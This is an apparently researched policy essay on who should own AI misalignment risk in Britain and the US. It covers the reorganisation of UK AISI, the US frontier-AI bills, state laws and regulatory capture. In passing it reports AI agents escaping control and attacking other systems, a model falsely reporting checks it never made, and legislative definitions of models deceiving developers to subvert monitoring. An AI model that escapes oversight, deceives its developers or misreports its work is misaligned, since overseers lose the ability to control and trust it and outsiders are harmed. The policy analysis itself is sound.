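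Lord Tarassenko made a more modest proposal to establish UK AISI by statute as an independent body, with the legal functions of testing models and advising the government and Parliament. Ministers would make any resulting rules. Tarassenko feared that a future government could close or repurpose UK AISI overnight because it was only a unit inside DSIT. A statute would make that harder, but it would not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model.

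Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use because regulators understood the risks and markets in their own sectors. In January ministers had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe AI-powered innovation. Lloyd also praised UK AISI, which had tested more than 30 models, and said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings.

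Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd answered that consistency was not always the most important aim and that each regulator was well placed to apply its own duties. That is a reasonable defence of different rules for different sectors, but it does not address the gap Holmes had asked about.

### The end of the science department

Burnham replaced Starmer the following month and split DSIT among three departments. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet did not mention the AI risk register or name a lead department for loss of control.

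A new AI Taskforce would drive the overall strategy. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published two days later, announced that Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, would chair it. Narayan became minister for AI, with the right to attend Cabinet, and would lead the Taskforce. Ministers wanted to copy the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which they said had shown what an empowered unit clearly accountable to the prime minister could do.

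The lines of accountability are less clear than that comparison suggests. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce's staff sit with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. Narayan also has a post in the business department, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes. Neither July document puts UK AISI under the Taskforce. In September the government linked the two through Jade Leung, making her both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

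DSIT's old arrangements were at least clearer about money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2026* (2026) explains that the department's most senior official was personally accountable to Parliament for how it spent public funds. The statement, published eight days before the fact sheet that announced the department's break-up, also shows that DSIT was the parent department of the communications and data protection regulators. Until July, one secretary of state therefore oversaw UK AISI and had formal ties to two of the forum's four members. Afterwards, an official who wanted to coordinate testing and regulation had to work across departments.

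Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, salary alignment and lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from an earlier one. Dunlop also pointed out that the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. This criticism is more persuasive about digital services than about misalignment. UK AISI moved as a complete unit and works mostly with developers, so it depends less on other departments' cooperation.

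The table compares Britain's arrangements for the six functions of an owner before and after the change.

| Function | Early 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | UK AISI and voluntary reports from developers | The same, while ministers consider reporting of near misses |
| Testing | UK AISI, with developers' consent | The same |
| Setting rules | Sector regulators, for uses of AI | The same |
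| Ordering correction | Sector regulators, in their own fields | The same |
| Emergencies | Ministers named no coordinating mechanism when an MP asked | The National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI are planning for incidents with AI agents |
| Answering for failure | The science secretary, for policy | The prime minister and the AI minister, for policy |

The biggest improvement is in emergencies. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would explore covering loss of control through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential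 services such as hospitals and utilities. The bill could make a hospital better prepared for a rogue agent, but a duty on hospitals would not stop a developer from losing control of a model during training.

Narayan's September statement also revealed an accountability problem. One of the summer's incidents with AI agents happened in UK AISI's own tests, where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. This was responsible, but it meant that the organisation that ran the tests also judged what had gone wrong.

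### What UK AISI still cannot do

UK AISI has moved closer to the prime minister without gaining any power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (17 November 2026) that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories for access. They think this access is under threat.

A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to see models, require incident reports, control internal deployment or halt a release. The committee stressed that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. Its members, all MPs, concluded that ministers accountable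 to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

There is a reasonable case for keeping UK AISI as it is. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argued that it should be independent and technical but not regulate. A company may tell a tester more if the tester cannot punish it, and UK AISI has had unusually good access on those terms. According to Tarassenko, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive an early version of Mythos for safety testing. But if UK AISI remains only a tester, another body would have to hold the powers that the committee found missing.

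The reorganisation has also complicated parliamentary scrutiny. The committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* examines the business department, while UK AISI is in the Cabinet Office. In its September letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the old science committee was still questioning Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's agents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that same month that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. MPs' interest in AI is spread across committees with different priorities.

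### Authority and attention

Running policy from a prime minister's office is often criticised for bringing authority but little sustained attention. It does bring authority, and a science secretary would have struggled to do as much in three days as Burnham did in late November. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On Sunday Burnham received a letter from UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, about the growing risks. On Monday the prime minister told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, had the letter published and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

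Moving UK AISI has not yet stopped its staff from giving the prime minister unwelcome warnings. The letter warned, while expressing high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this passage aloud, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

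Attention to AI safety increased between July and November. In July, the Taskforce's stated purpose was to transform public services and promote growth. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and the latest Budget had put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But this was an unusually eventful period, with a summer of misbehaving agents followed by a cyberattack on the work and pensions department, so the increase is weak evidence of how much attention AI safety would get in a quiet year.

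In July 2019, six months before Covid-19 reached Britain, the government dropped the ministerial sub-committee that oversaw preparations for threats and hazards. Planning for a no-deal Brexit was drawing officials away from pandemic work at the time. Ministers now cite the Vaccines Taskforce, which the government folded into other bodies in 2022, as a model. It succeeded quickly because it had plenty of money and a single measurable goal, whereas preventing loss of control of AI has no comparable point at which the work is complete.

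Tony Blair's Delivery Unit is a better precedent for lasting attention. From 2001 it tracked a short list of targets, such as hospital waiting times, and ministers had to explain their progress to Blair at regular meetings. This routine kept the prime minister's attention on these subjects even when they weren't in the news. The unit outlasted Blair's time in office and closed in 2010, after a change of government.

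UK AISI has lasted too. Sunak created it, and Starmer and Burnham kept it, so its researchers have worked on the same problems under three prime ministers. By December 2026, however, Labour had delivered neither the binding rules nor the statutory UK AISI it had promised. In September, Narayan told MPs that ministers were keeping all options open. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go.

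The criticism is therefore mostly right about political decisions but mostly wrong about technical work. Six prime ministers took office between July 2016 and July 2026, and each could rearrange the centre of government at will. Burnham's new committee must promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, and the announcement gave no timetable for its meetings. Parliament could make political attention more reliable by requiring UK AISI to report regularly on loss of control and ministers to reply, perhaps in the statute that Tarassenko wanted to secure the institute's independence.

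## How a single accountable institution would work

If UK AISI told ministers that a model was dangerous, someone would still need the legal power to make its developer act. A single institution accountable for misalignment risk would need a mandate that covers it, access to unreleased models, incident reports, and the power to order corrections or halt a model. It would also need technical staff, secure funding, and a leader whom elected politicians can question and dismiss.

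The most detailed recent designs are American. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, which did not pass, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing power. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models. Trahan revised it in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

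Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer then outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of all these bills will have to start again in the next one.

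### A mandate that covers misalignment

Because courts look for clear authority from Congress, the institution's statute should cover misalignment explicitly. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is partly explicit. Its definitions do not mention misalignment, but they include a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophic risk. To qualify, a single incident must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

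This definition would fit a model that escaped and shut down a city's power grid, but not the model that reports checks it never made. That model could harm far more than 50 people, but through thousands of separate trades, scans and conversations. A better mandate would cover any serious behaviour that developers and users did not intend, and reserve the high threshold for drastic measures such as halting a model.

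After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This would have addressed a failure that had just happened, but a model can also misbehave while contained.

### Reports of incidents

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The July text defines these as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), harm from a catastrophic risk, "Loss of control of such model", and a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests is sensible because developers often try to provoke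 deception, and the office would otherwise receive many useless reports.

Loss of control has no such exception. Unlike California's law, the bill also does not require that anyone die or be injured. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably count, and OpenAI's September breach might. But the bill does not define loss of control or include a definition in its list of required regulations. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of a run its staff were able to stop.

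The earlier draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The 15-day deadline would suit a fault that takes time to understand, but it is a long time to wait for news of an agent that is still breaking into other companies' systems.

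An owner should also hear from people other than the developer. The July FRONTIER Act would accept confidential reports from the public, which would let victims such as Hugging Face come forward. Employees are likely to know more, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, so an engineer who reported a dangerous model could lose their job. The bill would also exempt evaluators' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the office acted on what it knew.

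### Access to unreleased models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The other bills rely on private evaluators, which they call independent verification organisations. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license these organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

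In a June document on the Great American AI Act, the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also pay more for machine-learning specialists, who are expensive. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. This argument is persuasive for misalignment, because an evaluator that sees every company's models can compare them and notice a fault they share, while several competing evaluators might each see only one company's. Evaluators paid by developers also have a reason to keep their clients happy.

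The July bill also limits the evaluator requirement to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded newcomer could train one of the world's most capable models before selling much, and the bill would not require it to have an outside evaluator.

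### Correcting and halting a model

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary would write the rules and receive the reports, but the commerce secretary would hold the power to halt a model. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

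Because this power extends to development and internal use, the secretary could use it against misalignment before any product exists. But it is too drastic for most cases. The secretary probably could not have used it in September, because a few questions to a public chatbot come nowhere near causing $1 billion in damage. An accountable institution also needs intermediate powers, such as ordering a developer to retrain a model, remove some of its tools or repeat a test. The July bill relies mainly on the private evaluators for corrective action. The SAFE AI Act is more direct, since it would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

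Some people want the government to go to a judge before it acts. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A court can sometimes act within hours, but officials would first have to collect evidence about a model that the developer understands much better than they do. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, which is better suited to an attack that lasts a weekend. Its expiry dates limit the damage from a mistaken order.

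The written findings and the right to a hearing would also answer much of a complaint that a group of senators made in August. They wrote in a letter that the administration's recent actions on access to AI models raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

Other bills would give similar powers to different departments:

- **Homeland Security.** The department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
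- **Energy.** The 2025 version of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a mandatory testing programme in the Energy Department, and developers would have to submit their most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two senators were pressing for a vote on their bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
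- **A new department.** Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Passing several of these bills could recreate the confusion that a single accountable institution is meant to end. For example, the July FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Giving Homeland Security a separate shutdown power would contradict that provision.

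### The bills compared

The table compares the main 2026 bills on what a single accountable institution would need. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three newest bills does not cover that point.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (November) | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | CAISI, with a basis in statute | New under secretary of commerce | New regulator in Commerce | CAISI, as a regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce |
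| Link to misalignment | Assessments include loss of control | Loss of control; models that deceive developers | – | Liability for models' unintended actions; human oversight of development | – |
| Who tests models | Licensed private evaluators | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | Private evaluators | Government staff inside companies | Private evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Required; the public can report too | – | Required | – |
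| Power over models | Fines and court injunctions | Commerce secretary can halt development, release or internal use | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency halts | Developers need approval before release |
| Money and staff | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, fees and higher pay | No appropriation or special hiring power; limited fees | – | – | – |
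| Leader | Director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | – | – | – |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

The MONITOR Act gives the government the most control over releases, because a developer could not release an advanced model without a licence. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to misalignment because it covers internal deployment and would have the government do its own testing. Its liability rule would also make a developer pay if a model harmed a third party in a way nobody intended, which is close to the definition of misalignment.

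### Why naming an owner does not create capacity

The July FRONTIER Act creates its under secretary in one line of its definitions, which adds only that this person "shall be appointed by the Secretary". Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the under secretary's office would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing evaluators and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. It would also receive developers' incident reports, audits and unredacted safety documents. But the bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical staff.

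The June draft was much more practical. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from evaluators and large developers and pay technical experts more than the usual civil service rates. This would not have guaranteed the money, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the funds in another. Fees are somewhat more dependable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, although Congress still decides how much it can spend.

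A separate bill from Obernolte would put the federal AI standards office into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The July FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI, so passing both bills could put the duties in one office and the specialists in another, though Obernolte may have meant the bills to complement each other.

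The number of specialist teams would limit how many models the office could test. As an invented example, suppose five developers each produce four models a year that need testing, and one team takes six weeks to test a model. Testing all 20 models would take 120 weeks of team time. Three teams could supply 156 weeks a year, which is enough if the models are spread through the year. Two teams could supply only 104 weeks, enough for 17 models, so three would go untested. If the law also covered internal deployment and this doubled the number of tests, the office would need five teams.

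The law determines what happens to the untested models. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed office would let dangerous models through. Under a licensing system, the models would have to wait, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded office. Licensing is therefore safer when the office is short of staff, but it delays companies' releases because the government hasn't hired enough people.

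Congress cannot assume that CAISI is ready to be the single accountable institution. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act removed the earlier bar on stronger state laws. This matters because the July version was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and could have blocked their rules before the federal office could replace them. The revised bill still relies on private evaluators, and Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison describes the powers of the revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills but mentions no budget or staffing for any of them.

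### The offices that states have named

Three states have already assigned some of this work. Their laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under Senate Bill 53, normally prepares for and responds to emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, and has little experience judging training runs. The attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, and the state's technology department reviews each year whether the law's definitions need to change. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

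New York has come closest to creating a single accountable institution. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register with this office, report serious incidents to it within 72 hours and help to pay for it. The office can write regulations, while the attorney general takes violators to court. The department already knows how to supervise large companies and charge them for the cost. Because it would oversee both AI developers and banks, it might notice if a model caused trouble in both areas.

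Illinois puts more emphasis on outside checks. Its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, and the attorney general will enforce the law.

The California and New York offices can collect evidence and support penalties, but they cannot halt a model. Each state also has to find its own specialists to study the same few companies. The July FRONTIER Act offered a sensible way to share the work by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal duties. This would be more useful if states could also keep their own rules, as the November revision allows.

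### Who would oversee the owner

An agency head who ignores a danger should face questions from Congress and, if the answers are bad, lose the job. The July FRONTIER Act would make dismissal fairly easy, because the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who heads the agency. But the Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it votes on the department's other under secretaries, so senators would lose a chance to publicly question the candidate about misalignment.

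An agency head who is hard to dismiss can make unwelcome decisions with less fear of losing the job, but the US Constitution limits this protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to remove the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The president could almost certainly dismiss the head of a similar AI agency too, whether for failing to halt a dangerous model or for halting a popular one. Requiring the president to explain a dismissal to Congress would at least make the reason public.

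Several Senate committees have some jurisdiction over AI. The Commerce Committee oversees the department that most bills would put in charge, and the Judiciary, Intelligence, Armed Services and Homeland Security committees have related responsibilities. Having too many overseers can be as unhelpful as having too few. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

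In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill stalled that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators had been considering giving AI companies a duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models, while barring state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

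The idea of a select committee returned after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new majority. He proposed a select committee with "power and resources" that would work alongside the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. By the next day, Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish AI rules quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

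A select committee could hire specialist staff and keep asking about misalignment in quiet years. The main objection is that it would add another overseer to the many that already exist, unless other committees gave up some of their authority, which their chairs rarely want to do. Hickenlooper's proposal to complement those committees would avoid that fight but would still add an overseer. The new committee's influence would depend largely on whether it could write legislation or only hold hearings. The Senate Intelligence Committee, created in 1976, can write bills and authorise the intelligence agencies' budgets, so officials have good reason to answer its questions. By rule, the majority party has only one more seat than the minority, which would also suit Luján's bipartisan version. Hickenlooper's letter, by contrast, presented the committee partly as a way for Democrats to win voters'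 trust.

The Intelligence Committee is a less attractive model for openness because it does most of its work in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work in 2023 behind closed doors. Some secrecy would be unavoidable, for example when a developer describes how an AI model escaped its controls. But a committee could hear those details privately and still question the agency's head in public about what the agency did.

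### Cost, delay and a single point of failure

The direct cost of a new agency would be small. If five developers shared the $100 million a year in the June draft, each would pay $20 million. A developer just large enough to need an evaluator under the July FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its share would be roughly 0.6% of that. Preparing documents and waiting for decisions could cost much more. A narrow mandate would limit these costs, because a bank or hospital that only uses AI would have no new regulator to satisfy.

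Delay is a more serious objection. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the act became law in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A legislature can reduce the delay by building on an existing office and bringing in the simplest powers first. The SAFE AI Act does this to some extent, since the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. Incident reporting could start early too, because an office can receive reports before it has the staff to test models. In the meantime, the FTC and other regulators would keep their existing powers.

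The hardest objection to answer is that a single institution can be wrong. If its staff misunderstood a new kind of misalignment, every developer might follow the same bad rule. If its head did not want to act, other officials might assume they had no responsibility to step in. The July FRONTIER Act would increase this danger by barring all other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds.

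A legislature can give one institution the duty to act and still let others report dangers. State offices could keep receiving reports, sector regulators could keep the power to remove a faulty product from their fields, and outside evaluators could publish their methods so that other researchers can find mistakes. The July bill requires evaluators to refer imminent dangers to the commerce secretary, and Congress would receive a copy of every halt order. Congress should also receive every referral that the secretary rejects, with the reasons, because there would be no halt order for it to see if the secretary left a dangerous model running.

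## Whether one regulator is easier to capture than many

A commerce secretary might leave a dangerous model running because of an honest misjudgement or because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Captured officials may overlook a danger at a company's urging, or they may adopt rules that large companies support and smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics of a single AI regulator mostly warn about rules that shut out rivals. For misalignment, overlooked dangers matter more, because a regulator that shielded large developers from competition might still make them fix their models.

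### How companies gain influence

A regulator that cannot investigate has to rely on what companies tell it. About five companies train frontier models, and they hold nearly all the evidence about how the training went. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in July 2026, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan. An office that small would struggle to run its own experiments to check a developer's explanation of a model's strange behaviour.

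Companies may also influence the tests. Under OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, CAISI would work with developers to determine how to measure loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no accepted method yet, so developers would help design the tests they later take. It sees this as a choice made for speed, since the government could hire the staff and obtain the access to do the work alone. It also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill.

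People with that skill are scarce, and they move between government and industry. Jade Leung, the vice-chair of UK AISI, used to work at OpenAI. Dean Ball, who wrote the White House's AI action plan, was due to start at OpenAI as head of strategic futures on 6 July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). These moves are not evidence of capture, and an agency that refused to hire from developers would have few experts. Officials who are good at finding faults may also look more employable. But an official who hopes to work for one of five companies has a stronger reason to avoid offending them than an official with fifty possible employers.

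*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings. The report also found former members of the federal energy regulator working for firms connected to data centres. One former chairman's consulting firm represents a data-centre trade group in the rule-making of a regional electricity market that the regulator oversees.

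Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, and its report attributes Congress's failure to regulate AI to this lobbying. The figures are too broad to prove that, because they include lobbying on data centres and self-driving cars and count a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else. They also measure how much lobbying took place, not whether it succeeded.

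Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $20 million to its affiliates and still held $31 million when the second quarter ended, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported that Meta and Anthropic were also moving into political spending. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Rivalry between developers offers a regulator some protection from capture, because a developer has good reason to expose a favour that a competitor received. It offers less when they want the same thing, such as short reviews.

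Officials can also serve an industry without receiving anything from it. In the classic account of capture, a few organised interests with a lot at stake beat a large public whose members each have little at stake. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators learn to think like the industry. AI regulators and developers often trained in the same university groups and read the same papers. Both might assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. If this were wrong, an honest official with no interest in a job at a developer could still approve a dangerous model.

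For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how this influence worked in AI policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on (15 experts), advocacy (13), influence over academic research (ten) and information management (nine). They mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The interviews show what experts believe rather than how often capture happens, and they took place before several developers began asking for stricter laws. Still, agenda-setting is a serious concern for misalignment, because an agency could test models thoroughly for hacking skills and never examine whether they obey.

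### One regulator as one target

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint". Ball wrote the paper before moving to OpenAI. Officials who deal constantly with companies that know more than they do find it hard not to defer to them, so capture can happen without corruption. But Ball thinks developers may not be the greatest threat, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and each group could press the same agency for protection, such as a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball would rather have legislatures settle these conflicts openly.

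The chokepoint argument, like Lord Markham's objection to a single British regulator, is much weaker if the agency supervises only frontier developers. Such an agency could not require lawyers to review AI-written contracts, so most of these groups would have little reason to lobby it.

Ball also objects that government regulation is a monopoly, and proposes competition among private bodies instead. A public commission would license these bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify its safety practices. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. To discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection for every developer that body had certified.

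With so few developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke a private body's licence. If one body certified three of the five, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The commission would also be a single target for capture, which is partly why Ball would deny it broad power to write rules. The scheme's main reward, protection from lawsuits, concerns misuse. Ball would sensibly keep developers liable if a model escaped during internal use and harmed outsiders, so a developer worried mainly about misalignment would gain little from joining. The licensed evaluators in the July FRONTIER Act resemble Ball's private bodies, except that the largest developers would have to hire one.

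In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he called the idea of an AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The following month he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

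Sacks repeated the charge after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan on 30 November for audits, evaluators inside companies and government power to block models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks as calling these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process.

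*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most capable models. Such exemptions address most of Sacks's concern about small custom models but do less for an ambitious newcomer. The Institute for Security and Technology likens audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier, and says their effect depends on where a law sets the threshold and who pays. Exemptions also carry a safety risk, since people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

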